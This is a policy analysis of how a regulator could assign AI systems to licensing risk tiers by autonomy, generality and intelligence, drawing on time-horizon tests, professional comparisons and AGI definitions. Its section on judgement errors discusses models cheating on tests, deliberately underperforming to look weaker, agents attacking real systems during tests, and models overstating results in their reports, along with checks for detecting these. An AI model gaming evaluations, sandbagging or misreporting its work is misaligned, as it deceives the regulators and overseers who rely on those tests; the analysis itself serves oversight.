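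The Institute's scheme already records generality separately, and its test of many-step tasks covers part of goal complexity. It doesn't cover efficacy, except where the definition mentions complex actions in the real world. Anthropic's data show how much this leaves out. The company had Claude score clusters of agent actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks that a computer system is running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

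A verdict of strong or weak would thus rank a harmless monitor above a laboratory agent that could start a fire. This would be a serious flaw if the verdict decided everything, but here it is only one of three criteria. It is better to keep using the verdict to help set the tier and to record the system's profile in its file, so that the regulator can set conditions that fit what the agent can act on.

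### A line at one hour, one day or one month

A regulator could classify a system as highly autonomous if its time horizon exceeds a fixed length, counting a day as eight working hours and a month as about 168.

| Line | METR's test at 50% success | At 80% success | OpenAI's own research work, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Crossed in April 2025 by o3 (1 h 32 min) | Not crossed by GPT-5 in August 2025 (25 min) | Probably crossed at 50% (46% success on tasks of 2–4 hours) |
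| One day | Crossed in February 2026 by Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 h) | Crossed by September 2026, on Naam's extrapolation (26.7 h) | Not crossed at 50% (35% success on tasks of 4–8 hours) |
| One month | No tasks long enough to tell | No tasks long enough to tell | No figures |

Whether a model crosses the one-hour line can depend on a handful of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Yet *How to game the METR plot* points out that it succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks that took one to two hours. Its failure on every task of two to four hours lowered the whole curve, and with it the horizon, so the regulator would have classified the model as weak because of tasks at least twice as long as the line required.

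The success rate matters just as much. GPT-5 was well over the one-hour line at a 50 per cent success rate and well under it at 80 per cent, so a law that set a one-hour threshold without naming a rate would leave it unclear whether that model was covered. For a licence, 50 per cent seems the safer choice, because an operator who can check the results can discard the failures, and an unreliable agent can still do damage.

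If the threshold is one day, the result depends on how the regulator treats the uncertainty in the estimates. Opus 4.6 passes on METR's central estimate of 12 hours, but the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours. A different choice of curve could also cut the estimate by 35 per cent, to 7.8 hours, just short of the threshold. Opus 4.5 fails on its central estimate of about five hours, but the upper end of its interval was 2.3 times that, or more than 11 hours. Neither model passes at the lower end, only Opus 4.6 passes on the central estimate, and both pass at the upper end, Opus 4.5 first. The upper end fits the scheme best, because the developer bears the burden of proof and a system counts as strong unless the test can rule that out.

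The date when a model reaches the one-month threshold of 168 hours can only be extrapolated. Getting there from 12 hours takes almost four doublings, and Newsroom America reports METR's doubling time as about four months, which would put the crossing around May 2027. Starting instead from the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval gives July 2026, and the lower end gives October 2027. If the upper end is right, a model may already have crossed the threshold, and no published test could have detected it.

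The choice of line depends partly on what the tier is for. Aguirre's essay described long-range planning as a weakness of AI systems in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, so a one-hour line roughly marks a level of autonomy that the essay still treated as lacking. That line would now cover every leading model in an ordinary scaffold. A one-month line comes closer to the idea of replacing a worker, but a regulator could not enforce it today. One day is the longest of the three that existing tests can support, and they support it only roughly.

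### Where the judgement goes wrong

Weak scaffolds make a system look less autonomous than it is, as happened with Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Testers should therefore try several scaffolds. Like METR, they should tune scaffolds on practice tasks, so that they aren't fitted to the test itself, and check whether the model failed because it reached its token limit. They should also read a sample of the failures. If a run ended because a tool returned an error, a regulator should not accept it as evidence of weak autonomy.

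A model may also behave differently when tested. Cheating raises the score, so METR uses both software and people to look for it, and several reviewers check the flagged runs. Deliberate underperformance would lower the score and is harder to detect because it may look like ordinary failure. Test conditions can also change behavior without any deception by the model. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but METR's test has no person to ask, so a system that would normally pause has to guess.

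Regulators can check whether a model is underperforming on the licensing test by comparing its results with evidence that the test cannot influence. Records from the developer's own staff are the obvious choice because they exist before release. If an agent fails most five-hour tasks in the test but routinely finishes them for the company's engineers, the regulator should rely on the engineers' records. Testers can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If its score rises much more than so little training could explain, that suggests the model already had the ability. Neither check works well if the model underperforms everywhere. Testing with live internet access also carries its own risks, and in 2026 agents attacked real systems during tests.

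Finally, models outgrow tests, which can make estimates of their abilities unreliable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example from a different set of tasks, on which OpenAI's model had to answer at once without writing out its reasoning. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the benchmarks, and the set had no long tasks to balance them. The fitted horizon was 150 minutes. When the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate dropped to about 19 minutes. The same model would therefore have been above a one-hour threshold by the first estimate and below it by the second.

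Longer tasks with measured human times would fix this, but they are expensive. Timing five people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take 100 months of skilled work from people who are in demand elsewhere. Estimating the times is cheaper, and METR already does so for most of its long tasks, but this adds uncertainty about the tasks that matter most.

A regulator can avoid part of the expense by setting the threshold well inside the range of task lengths that the test covers, and by counting any system that solves nearly all of the longest tasks as strong, without estimating how far beyond them it could go. The regulator would then need a precise horizon only for systems near the threshold, where tasks of the right length are still affordable. The developer of a system that passes everything could still contest the verdict, but would have to pay for the longer test.

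## Judging whether a system is general and expert-level

A regulator can judge autonomy separately, but has to judge generality and intelligence together. Under the scheme, a narrow system has to match human experts only on its best tasks, while a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks. The regulator therefore has to decide whether a system is general before knowing which test of expertise applies.

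Suppose a program reads X-rays as well as a radiologist and can also chat, translate and write code at a mediocre level. A regulator who calls it narrow will record it as weak in generality and strong in intelligence. A regulator who calls it general will record it as strong in generality and weak in intelligence, because it is expert in one skill rather than a broad range. Either way, it is strong in one of the two properties, so the disagreement doesn't affect its tier. The disagreement starts to matter as the program gains more expert skills, because a general system that is expert in enough fields is strong in both. Neither document specifies how many fields are enough.

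### What counts as general

The Institute's definition of strong generality covers a system's scope and its ability to learn and to do tasks it wasn't trained for. Its examples are GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and many video games without being given the rules. Its counterexamples are AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators.

The EU's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a working rule. The model must have been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and it must be able to generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly this much computation to train a model with a billion parameters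 on a large amount of data.

The rule is only indicative. A model that somebody trained with 10²⁴ FLOP purely to transcribe speech meets both conditions, but the Commission leaves it out because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Applied to the Institute's own examples, the two approaches disagree about half the time:

| System | Institute's definition | EU working rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | General-purpose |
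| Image generator trained with more than 10²³ FLOP | Not general | General-purpose |
| MuZero | General | Not general-purpose, because it only plays games |
| AlphaFold | Not general | Not general-purpose, because it only predicts molecular shapes |

The two sides disagree over image generators because they count tasks differently. The Act's preamble treats flexible content generation as suited to many tasks, since the same model can illustrate a manual, design an advertisement or forge a photograph. The Institute seems to count all of that as one task, making pictures. The EU's reading is better for tracing how people might use a model, while the Institute's more closely fits its concern about machines that can do whole jobs.

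MuZero is a strange example for a scheme that licenses particular systems. Its learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can only play chess. A regulator who followed the advice to classify what a developer deploys would call each network narrow.

Learning is the hardest of the three parts to test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them. A chatbot can learn an invented card game from a page of rules and play it competently, but retain none of this in the next conversation. The Institute must count this temporary learning as significant, since GPT-4 is one of its examples.

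The Act also applies these ideas in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for placing a model in the strictest class, for models with systemic risk. The Commission uses them to decide whether a model that is already general-purpose belongs in that class even if its training compute is below the threshold. One criterion covers test results, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new and distinct tasks, how autonomous it is, and what tools it can use. Other criteria are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users.

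Annex XIII therefore covers generality and autonomy much as the tiers do, but it gives no weights and sets a number for only one criterion, reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. An official can weigh the other criteria case by case, which is more flexible than counting three yes-or-no answers, but a developer can't work out the outcome in advance.

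To test generality, a regulator could write several families of new tasks, keep them private, and record how many the system handles without further training. It could then teach the system a few invented tasks through written instructions and examples, and test it again. The leading chatbots would pass easily. It would be harder to judge models built for one field, such as biology or robotics, that retain some of the broad abilities of the language model they are based on.

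### A grid of performance and breadth

Morris (2023) and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI*, separated how well a system performs from how widely. Their grid has two columns, narrow and general, and a row for each level of performance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the levels in its summary of the paper:

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
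| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system earns a level in the general column by reaching that level's standard on most tasks. The grid puts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at Virtuoso in the narrow column, but it puts the general systems of about 2024 only at Emerging. The paper rates what a system could do rather than how people currently use it, which suits a licence that a developer needs before release.

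The grid shows that "human expert" can refer to different levels of skill. If an expert is anyone who does a job for a living, matching experts means matching the typical professional, which is the Competent level. If an expert is someone other professionals consult, the standard is closer to the 90th percentile. Among 1,000 accountants, a system that just met the first standard would rank about 500th, and one that just met the second would rank about 100th. A system could easily meet the first standard and fail the second, and the Institute's definition is compatible with either.

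The word "most" is also vague, and definitions differ on whom to compare a system with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as median human ability on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the grid's Competent level, but the grid compares systems with skilled adults. The two standards differ greatly on many tasks. For example, the median human can't prepare a company's accounts.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who include generality among the four properties in their profile of agents, object that the grid allows only two degrees of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents, they replace the two columns with five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. The tiers still require a yes-or-no decision on generality, but a graded record would show whether a system was barely general or almost unlimited,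 and the regulator could use it when setting conditions.

### A score across ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace vague words with a score. It counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The score covers ten domains of ability, worth ten points each, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests.

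Each domain has parts with their own points. Mathematics gives two points each to arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A person judges whether a system can do the kind of task described, using sample questions and whatever good tests exist at the time. The authors accept that two graders may reach different totals. Their own results were:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
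|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it could not carry what it had learned from one session to the next. The sample tasks include recalling yesterday's grocery list and applying a format the user explained earlier in the week.

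Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and their website listed no later models as of August 2026. A regulator who wanted to use the method on a current system would therefore have to grade it. The 2025 scores are a poor guide to the models of December 2026, which may score higher in several of the weak domains.

The result also depends on how the domain scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional ability in one domain conceal a complete absence of ability in another. GPT-5's scores across the ten domains have an average of 57 per cent, a median of 50 per cent and a minimum of zero, so with a pass mark of 55 per cent it would pass on the average and fail on the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and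 they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

"A Definition of AGI" also warns that workarounds, such as using a very long input to make up for missing memory or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall, can create a "brittle illusion of general capability". That concern is fair if the goal is to measure how close a model is to human cognition. A regulator has less reason to care how the system does the job, because an agent that stores its memories in a text file and rereads them can still replace a worker if the method works well enough.

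Burnell and colleagues take the more useful approach for licensing. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people it is compared with the same tools. Their framework covers ten abilities, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. For each ability, evaluators would give the system private, independently checked tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and report the percentage of people the system beats.

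The paper proposes a way to measure AI systems but has so far profiled only hypothetical ones. It says that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

Neither framework can establish whether a system is strong in intelligence, because neither compares it with experts. A system that scored all 100 points on the framework from Hendrycks and colleagues would match a highly proficient educated adult, not a specialist such as a tax lawyer. The frameworks are better evidence of breadth, which professional tests tend to neglect.

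### Comparisons with people who do the work

The most direct test is to give a system and a professional the same job and ask another professional whose work is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) did this with tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, nursing and law. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished example of each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the example with a model's version, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71 per cent.

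These figures count ties as successes, which favours the model. Suppose a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 45. It wins or ties 55 per cent of the time, even though it loses more often than it wins. Giving each side half of every tie lowers its score to 42.5 per cent. If a regulator set the pass mark at 50 per cent, the model would pass under the first method and fail under the second.

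Newer results are less useful for licensing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ran its own version of the tasks and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the highest rating in April, at 1,785. This is an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on how often graders prefer one model's work to another's. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 200-point lead should win about three quarters of comparisons. But unless professionals are rated on the same scale, even a very high rating can't show that a model matches them.

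The result also depends on which work is tested. GDPval gives the system a complete description of the task and accepts one answer, so it leaves out most of the conversation and revision in a real job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used whole projects from freelance marketplaces, such as product designs, videos and architectural drawings, and assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. Newer models will have raised that figure, but the gap between its results and GDPval's that autumn came mostly from how the tests differed. A regulator relying on GDPval could have judged the best systems close to expert level, while one relying on *Remote Labor Index* could have judged them far below it, and both would have had data from professionals.

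A comparison group can also be less expert than its name suggests. *Keep the Future Human* reports that the average expert scored 70 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 88 per cent for OpenAI's o3. Those experts held or were studying for doctorates in the subject. The human scores on AIME, a mathematics contest that researchers often use in the same way, come from American secondary-school students. These students are very talented, but a model that beats them has not necessarily matched working mathematicians.

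### Strengths and gaps in 2026

The ability of the best systems in 2026 is very uneven. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems collected by the research group Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That score is well beyond expert level, by any definition, on a test of mathematical problem-solving.

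A month later Epoch published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch had asked models to invent a method for training AI as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gave, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' reports made the results sound better than they were.

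These results come from different models, so part of the contrast may be because Astra is newer. Epoch also tried two later models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method. Still, the pattern fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on tasks a computer can check. A computer can check whether a proof is right, but a researcher choosing a training method has to decide which ideas deserve an experiment and when to abandon one.

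Some gaps are in tasks that need no professional knowledge. The nonprofit ARC Prize tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two leading models of spring 2026 scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The analysts read 160 records of the attempts and found that the models often understood what a single move did but misunderstood how the whole puzzle worked. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are evidence of how uneven a strong system can be, not of current limits.

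Different systems may have similar weak points. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several models. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest in nearly all of them, while planning, reasoning about how to reach a goal, and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. If this pattern holds widely, a rule that requires expert ability in every domain would give every leading model the same verdict because of a few shared weaknesses.

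*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how unevenly a model performs across tasks. For each task, it subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides by the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people differ. This gives the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the average person, with extreme values cut off at, for example, 3. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across tasks.

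They worked through two tasks for two Google models:

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above | 1.02 below | 0.49 above | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 1.38 above | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven. If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.38 puts it at about the 92nd percentile, above the grid's 90th-percentile mark for an expert, but its result on visual puzzles alone puts it at about the 68th. The model would therefore count as expert if a regulator averaged the two tasks, but not if it required an expert score on each.

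The index measures only how evenly a system performs across domains, so it can't establish whether the system is general and expert-level. A system that is equally bad at everything has an index of zero, and so does one that is equally excellent. A high index is a useful warning that the system's average hides differences between domains, which the regulator should then examine individually.

### Expert in seven domains out of ten

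Suppose a regulator tests a general system in ten professional domains and sets the pass mark at the 90th percentile of people who work in each. The system reaches these percentiles:

| Domain | Percentile | Domain | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97 | Medicine | 92 |
| Mathematics | 96 | Chemistry | 91 |
| Law | 95 | Graphic design | 60 |
| Physics | 94 | Planning research | 40 |
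| Accounting | 93 | Negotiation | 20 |

The system is at expert level in seven domains and below it in three. Its median percentile is 92.5 and its average is 77.8, so it is strong in intelligence if the regulator uses the median but weak if the regulator uses the average. It is also weak under a rule that requires expert level in every domain, and would remain weak if it improved to the 89th percentile in the three domains where it falls short.

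The choice of domains can change the verdict even when the system stays the same. Suppose the regulator merges mathematics, physics and chemistry into one science domain, splits graphic design into print and web design, and splits negotiation into sales and mediation. The list still has ten domains, but the system is now expert in only five. If it does equally well in both halves of each split domain, its median score falls to 76, halfway between medicine at 92 and design at 60, and it now counts as weak. There is no natural way to count fields of work. Morris and colleagues note that one official American classification has 232 work activities, while a European one has about 14,000 skills.

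The Institute's examples help in choosing among these rules. Both of its documents list o3 as strong in intelligence. Elsewhere, Aguirre's essay says only that o3, with tools and a scaffold, was possibly at expert level, "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". It also describes planning and flexible problem-solving as weaknesses of models at the time. A rule requiring expert ability in every domain would have excluded o3, so "a broad range of tasks" must mean something looser. GPT-4 matched or exceeded typical people on bar exams and university entrance tests, yet both documents call it weak. The threshold is therefore above typical human performance on exams and below expert ability in every domain.

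On that reading, the system in the example is strong, because its seven expert domains cover more than o3's list and include most of the work of several professions.

Besides the Institute's examples, there is another good argument against requiring expert ability in every domain. A developer could keep a system in a lower tier indefinitely by leaving one gap in its abilities, such as graphic design, and that gap would do little to protect anyone from the system's skill in chemistry. Adding domains to the list would also make a system less likely to count as strong, so a regulator that listed more domains would end up with weaker rules. Under a rule that required expert ability in only a certain number of domains, a gap in one domain would not cancel strengths in others.

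The opposite argument is that the scheme is concerned with machines that can replace people, and most jobs need several abilities at once. A system that drafts excellent contracts but can't negotiate one will not replace a lawyer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, finds that the systems of 2025 fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues for a similar reason, because the test requires parity across the whole profile of abilities. This standard is reasonable for defining AGI but less suitable as one of three criteria for a licence, because a system can cause serious harm without being able to do an entire job.

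All of these rules also treat domains as interchangeable, so expertise in virology counts the same as expertise in graphic design. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that policy should follow specific dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research, instead of a general threshold. A regulator using the tiers should at least record such abilities separately, so that it doesn't miss one in a system rated "weak overall".

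### Naming the experts and the pass mark

A developer can't prepare a licence application, and a court can't review a refusal, until the regulator has published its choices. The main ones are these:

| Choice | Harder for a system to count as strong | Easier for a system to count as strong | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Leading specialists | Educated adults | People who do the job for a living, with at least five years' experience |
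| Pass mark | 90th percentile | Wins or ties in half of comparisons | Equal to the typical professional, with ties split |
| Domains | Every domain on the list | Any few domains | At least half of a fixed, published list |
| Type of work | Whole projects | Exam questions | Both short tasks and whole projects, with either enough |
| Tools | None | Best available scaffold | Best available scaffold, with the same tools for the people |

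The suggested comparison group is the typical professional because that is who a company would replace. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates Hendrycks and colleagues highly for stating exactly whom they compare a system with, and a regulator should be at least as exact. A tester can recruit "lawyers with five or more years of practice in commercial contracts, working for up to eight hours with legal databases", but "expert lawyers" is too vague.

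The 90th percentile would be a more natural meaning of "expert", but measuring it reliably takes a large comparison group. In a group of 20 lawyers, only two are above the mark, and replacing one of them could move it considerably. The middle of the group is much more stable. Burnell and colleagues similarly avoid comparing a system with the best person in a sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to calculate. They also recommend stating the uncertainty of every result, since poor prompts, tests that measure the wrong ability, and random variation between runs can all shift a score.

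If the results are too uncertain to show whether a system meets the threshold, the developer should have to show that it falls below it, as with the test of autonomy. Running more tasks in the disputed domains would be better than arguing over the existing ones. The regulator should also keep the tasks private and replace them regularly, because a developer could train a model on published tasks.

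Lobbying would be most effective on the list of domains, since merging or splitting a few can change a verdict. A regulator could reduce the temptation to lobby by fixing the list before it receives any applications and basing it on an existing statistical classification of occupations. It could then group the occupations by the number of people employed in them. This list would neglect small fields with large risks, so the separate record of dangerous abilities would have to cover them.

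Under these rules, the leading models of 2026 would probably all count as strong in intelligence. GPT-5.2 was already winning or tying most comparisons with professionals a year ago, and later models are considerably better. Some developers would object that the test no longer distinguishes between their products. But if the pass mark rose as models improved, a system could become far more capable over several years while its classification stayed the same.

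## Turning three judgements into a tier

Once a regulator has a yes or a no for autonomy, generality and intelligence, the tier is their sum. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0:

risk tier = autonomy + generality + intelligence

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. One combination gives RT-0, three give RT-1, three give RT-2 and one gives RT-3. A system that exceeds the computation limits goes to RT-4 whatever the answers. Otherwise, the tier depends only on the number of yes answers, so two systems with none of the three properties in common can face the same licence conditions.

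### Scoring real systems

The Future of Life Institute scores three example systems. AlphaFold is expert but neither general nor autonomous, so it scores 1. GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of GPT-4, could answer questions, write text and help with simple code, but it was inaccurate and reasoned poorly, so it also scores 1. OpenAI's o3 was just as broad and could answer doctoral-level science questions, so it scores 2.

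The Institute's lists of examples and non-examples settle most of the verdicts for several other systems:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes | RT-1 |
| GPT-3 | No | Yes | No | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | No | RT-1 |
| o3 | No | Yes | Yes | RT-2 |
| MuZero | Not stated | Yes | Yes | RT-2, or RT-3 if autonomous |
| Driverless car | Yes | No | Depends on the comparison | RT-1 or RT-2 |
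| Trading bot | Yes | No | Depends on the comparison | RT-1 or RT-2 |

GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3, but it stays in the same tier because it didn't reach expert level. The count goes up only when one of the three judgements changes.

The Institute lists MuZero as both general and expert-level. *Keep the Future Human* also groups it with GPT-4 and Claude as general-purpose AI. If the regulator decides that MuZero is not autonomous, it falls in RT-2 with o3, although MuZero plays games and o3 answers questions about chemistry and biology.

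MuZero might count as autonomous. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, and MuZero chooses all of its own moves without help. This literally fits "many-step tasks" and would put a games program in RT-3. A regulator who instead classified only the chess network would call it narrow and put it in RT-1 or RT-2. The easiest fix is to count only tasks with effects outside the program, because a long game of Go doesn't endanger anyone.

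### A car that drives better than people

The Institute lists driverless cars as autonomous but not general, so their tier depends only on whether they match human experts at driving. A robotaxi company such as Waymo might show that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same roads.

That may not be enough, because human drivers as a group include drunk, exhausted and newly licensed ones. Professional drivers are a better match for "experts". If ordinary drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, professionals two and the robotaxi three, the car would beat the public and still be weak in intelligence. At one crash per million miles, it would beat both groups. The regulator should also check that the car completes its trips, because a car that stops in every difficult situation will rarely hit anything. A car that passes both checks belongs in RT-2, the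 same tier as o3.

This means a robotaxi can move to a stricter tier by becoming safer, while a car that drives worse and would injure more people stays in RT-1. Treating skill as a source of risk makes some sense for a general model, since the same skill can serve many purposes, but a car's skill at driving is most of what makes it safe. Existing vehicle rules limit the damage, but a trading bot has the same problem.

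### A frontier agent in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Suppose a customer runs Astra in an ordinary programming scaffold with tools.

Astra clearly meets the definition of generality, since GPT-4 already did. It would also very probably count as strong in intelligence if compared with typical professionals.

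Autonomy is the judgement most open to dispute. Claude Opus 4.6 had already crossed a one-day threshold on METR's central estimate, and OpenAI would find it hard to show that Astra, its newer model, falls short. But in OpenAI's own research work, agents still failed or needed help with most tasks of that length. A regulator who relied on those records and required a 50 per cent success rate would find that Astra misses the threshold and put it in RT-2. If the benchmark decides and the developer bears the burden of proof, as the scheme intends, Astra is in RT-3.

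Brockman's remark is weak evidence either way, because a company gains from calling its new product AGI. But OpenAI would still find it awkward to tell a licensing authority that the same product lacked autonomy, because its own definition of AGI requires autonomy.

The other leading models would probably get the same result. If so, the count would still separate one company's products, placing a protein predictor in RT-1, a closed chat product without tools in RT-2 and an agent in RT-3. It would also separate the leading agents from weaker ones, but not from each other or from much stronger successors that stayed below the computation limits.

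Aguirre's essay has a finer scale for general systems. Aguirre uses "partial AGI" for an "expert-competitive" system, which performs most tasks at human expert level with "significant but limited autonomy". Full AGI performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. Aguirre compares it to the combined ability of a large group of top experts. The gap between partial and full AGI is large, but both would fall in RT-3 if the regulator counted limited autonomy as strong.

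A regulator could add a second, higher threshold for each property and score each property 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 6. A model that matched the best specialists in most fields would then score higher than one that matched typical professionals. This would let the regulator track progress beyond the original thresholds without changing them. However, the regulator would have to define three more thresholds and test models against them, at levels where tests are already running out of hard tasks.

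### Whether any two properties are equally risky

RT-2 contains passive expert systems like o3, skilled robotaxis and clumsy general agents, which can do different kinds of harm. Someone may ask an expert system for help with a weapon, a robotaxi can hurt people only on the road, and a clumsy agent can make mistakes that nobody notices until later.

RT-2 systems also differ in how far they are from RT-3. A programmer can put a passive expert model in a scaffold in an afternoon. A clumsy agent needs a better model, which may already be available or may take a long time to arrive. There is no practical way to make a robotaxi do a lawyer's work. If the tiers are meant to guard against systems that combine all three properties, passive experts deserve the most attention in RT-2.

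But *Keep the Future Human* also gives a reason to worry more about the robotaxi or the clumsy agent. It describes autonomy as a spectrum, from passive tools to agents that act with little outside input, and predicts that systems will become harder to predict as they move along it. Neither argument includes data on how much harm each pair of properties has caused, so the equal weights are a convention.

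Unequal weights wouldn't obviously be better. If generality counted double, o3 would score 3 and the robotaxi 2, which seems reasonable, but GPT-3 would also score 2. That would put it above AlphaFold and level with the robotaxi, which is hard to defend for a model that mostly made mistakes. A simple sum also keeps companies from lobbying over the weights. A regulator can name the worst misfits, as Aguirre does with expert virology systems, and move them up a tier.

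### When the properties rise together

Aguirre concedes that raising one property tends to raise the others, and the essay's account of language models helps to explain why. Predicting text well takes many abilities, so developers who pushed for better predictions got a more general system. More recently, developers trained models to reason at length before they answer. On GPQA's science questions, scores rose from 56 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 88 per cent for o3. They also retrain models to use tools and scaffolds better. A model that can reason through a long problem and use tools is also better at long tasks, so raising its intelligence also raises its autonomy.

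This matters most for the middle tiers. Imagine 1,000 systems, half of them strong in each property:

| | RT-0 | RT-1 | RT-2 | RT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties unrelated | 125 | 375 | 375 | 125 |
| Properties always rise together | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Real systems fall between these extremes. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can become superhuman without gaining any breadth, so the link is weak for specialised programs, but it is much stronger for general models. Each generation of general models may pass through RT-2 on the way to RT-3 unless the developer works to keep the model passive.

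The systems that stayed in RT-2 would then be narrow autonomous ones such as robotaxis, which worry the Institute least. The scheme could still work if RT-3 were expensive enough to push developers to resist the drift. But legislators shouldn't expect today's leading general models to be spread evenly across the tiers.

### How errors combine

Suppose that each verdict is right 90 per cent of the time and that errors are independent. A system that is truly strong in all three properties reaches RT-3 only if all three verdicts are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73 per cent. A system that truly belongs in RT-2 is slightly more likely to be placed correctly, because the regulator may miss a property it has and credit it with the one it lacks, and these two mistakes cancel out.

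| True tier | Rated RT-0 | Rated RT-1 | Rated RT-2 | Rated RT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| RT-1 | 8.1% | 74.7% | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| RT-2 | 0.9% | 16.3% | 74.7% | 8.1% |
| RT-3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 24.3% | 72.9% |

More than a quarter of the most dangerous systems would therefore get a licence with terms that are too light. Placing 95 per cent of RT-3 systems correctly would require each verdict to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time. That is hard to achieve when the upper end of the confidence interval for a model's time horizon can be more than ten times the lower end.

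Ratings are also less reliable for rare classes. Suppose 1,000 developers apply, and 900 of the systems belong in RT-1, 80 in RT-2 and 20 in RT-3. At the error rates in the table, the regulator would rate about 29 systems RT-3, but only about 15 of them would belong there.

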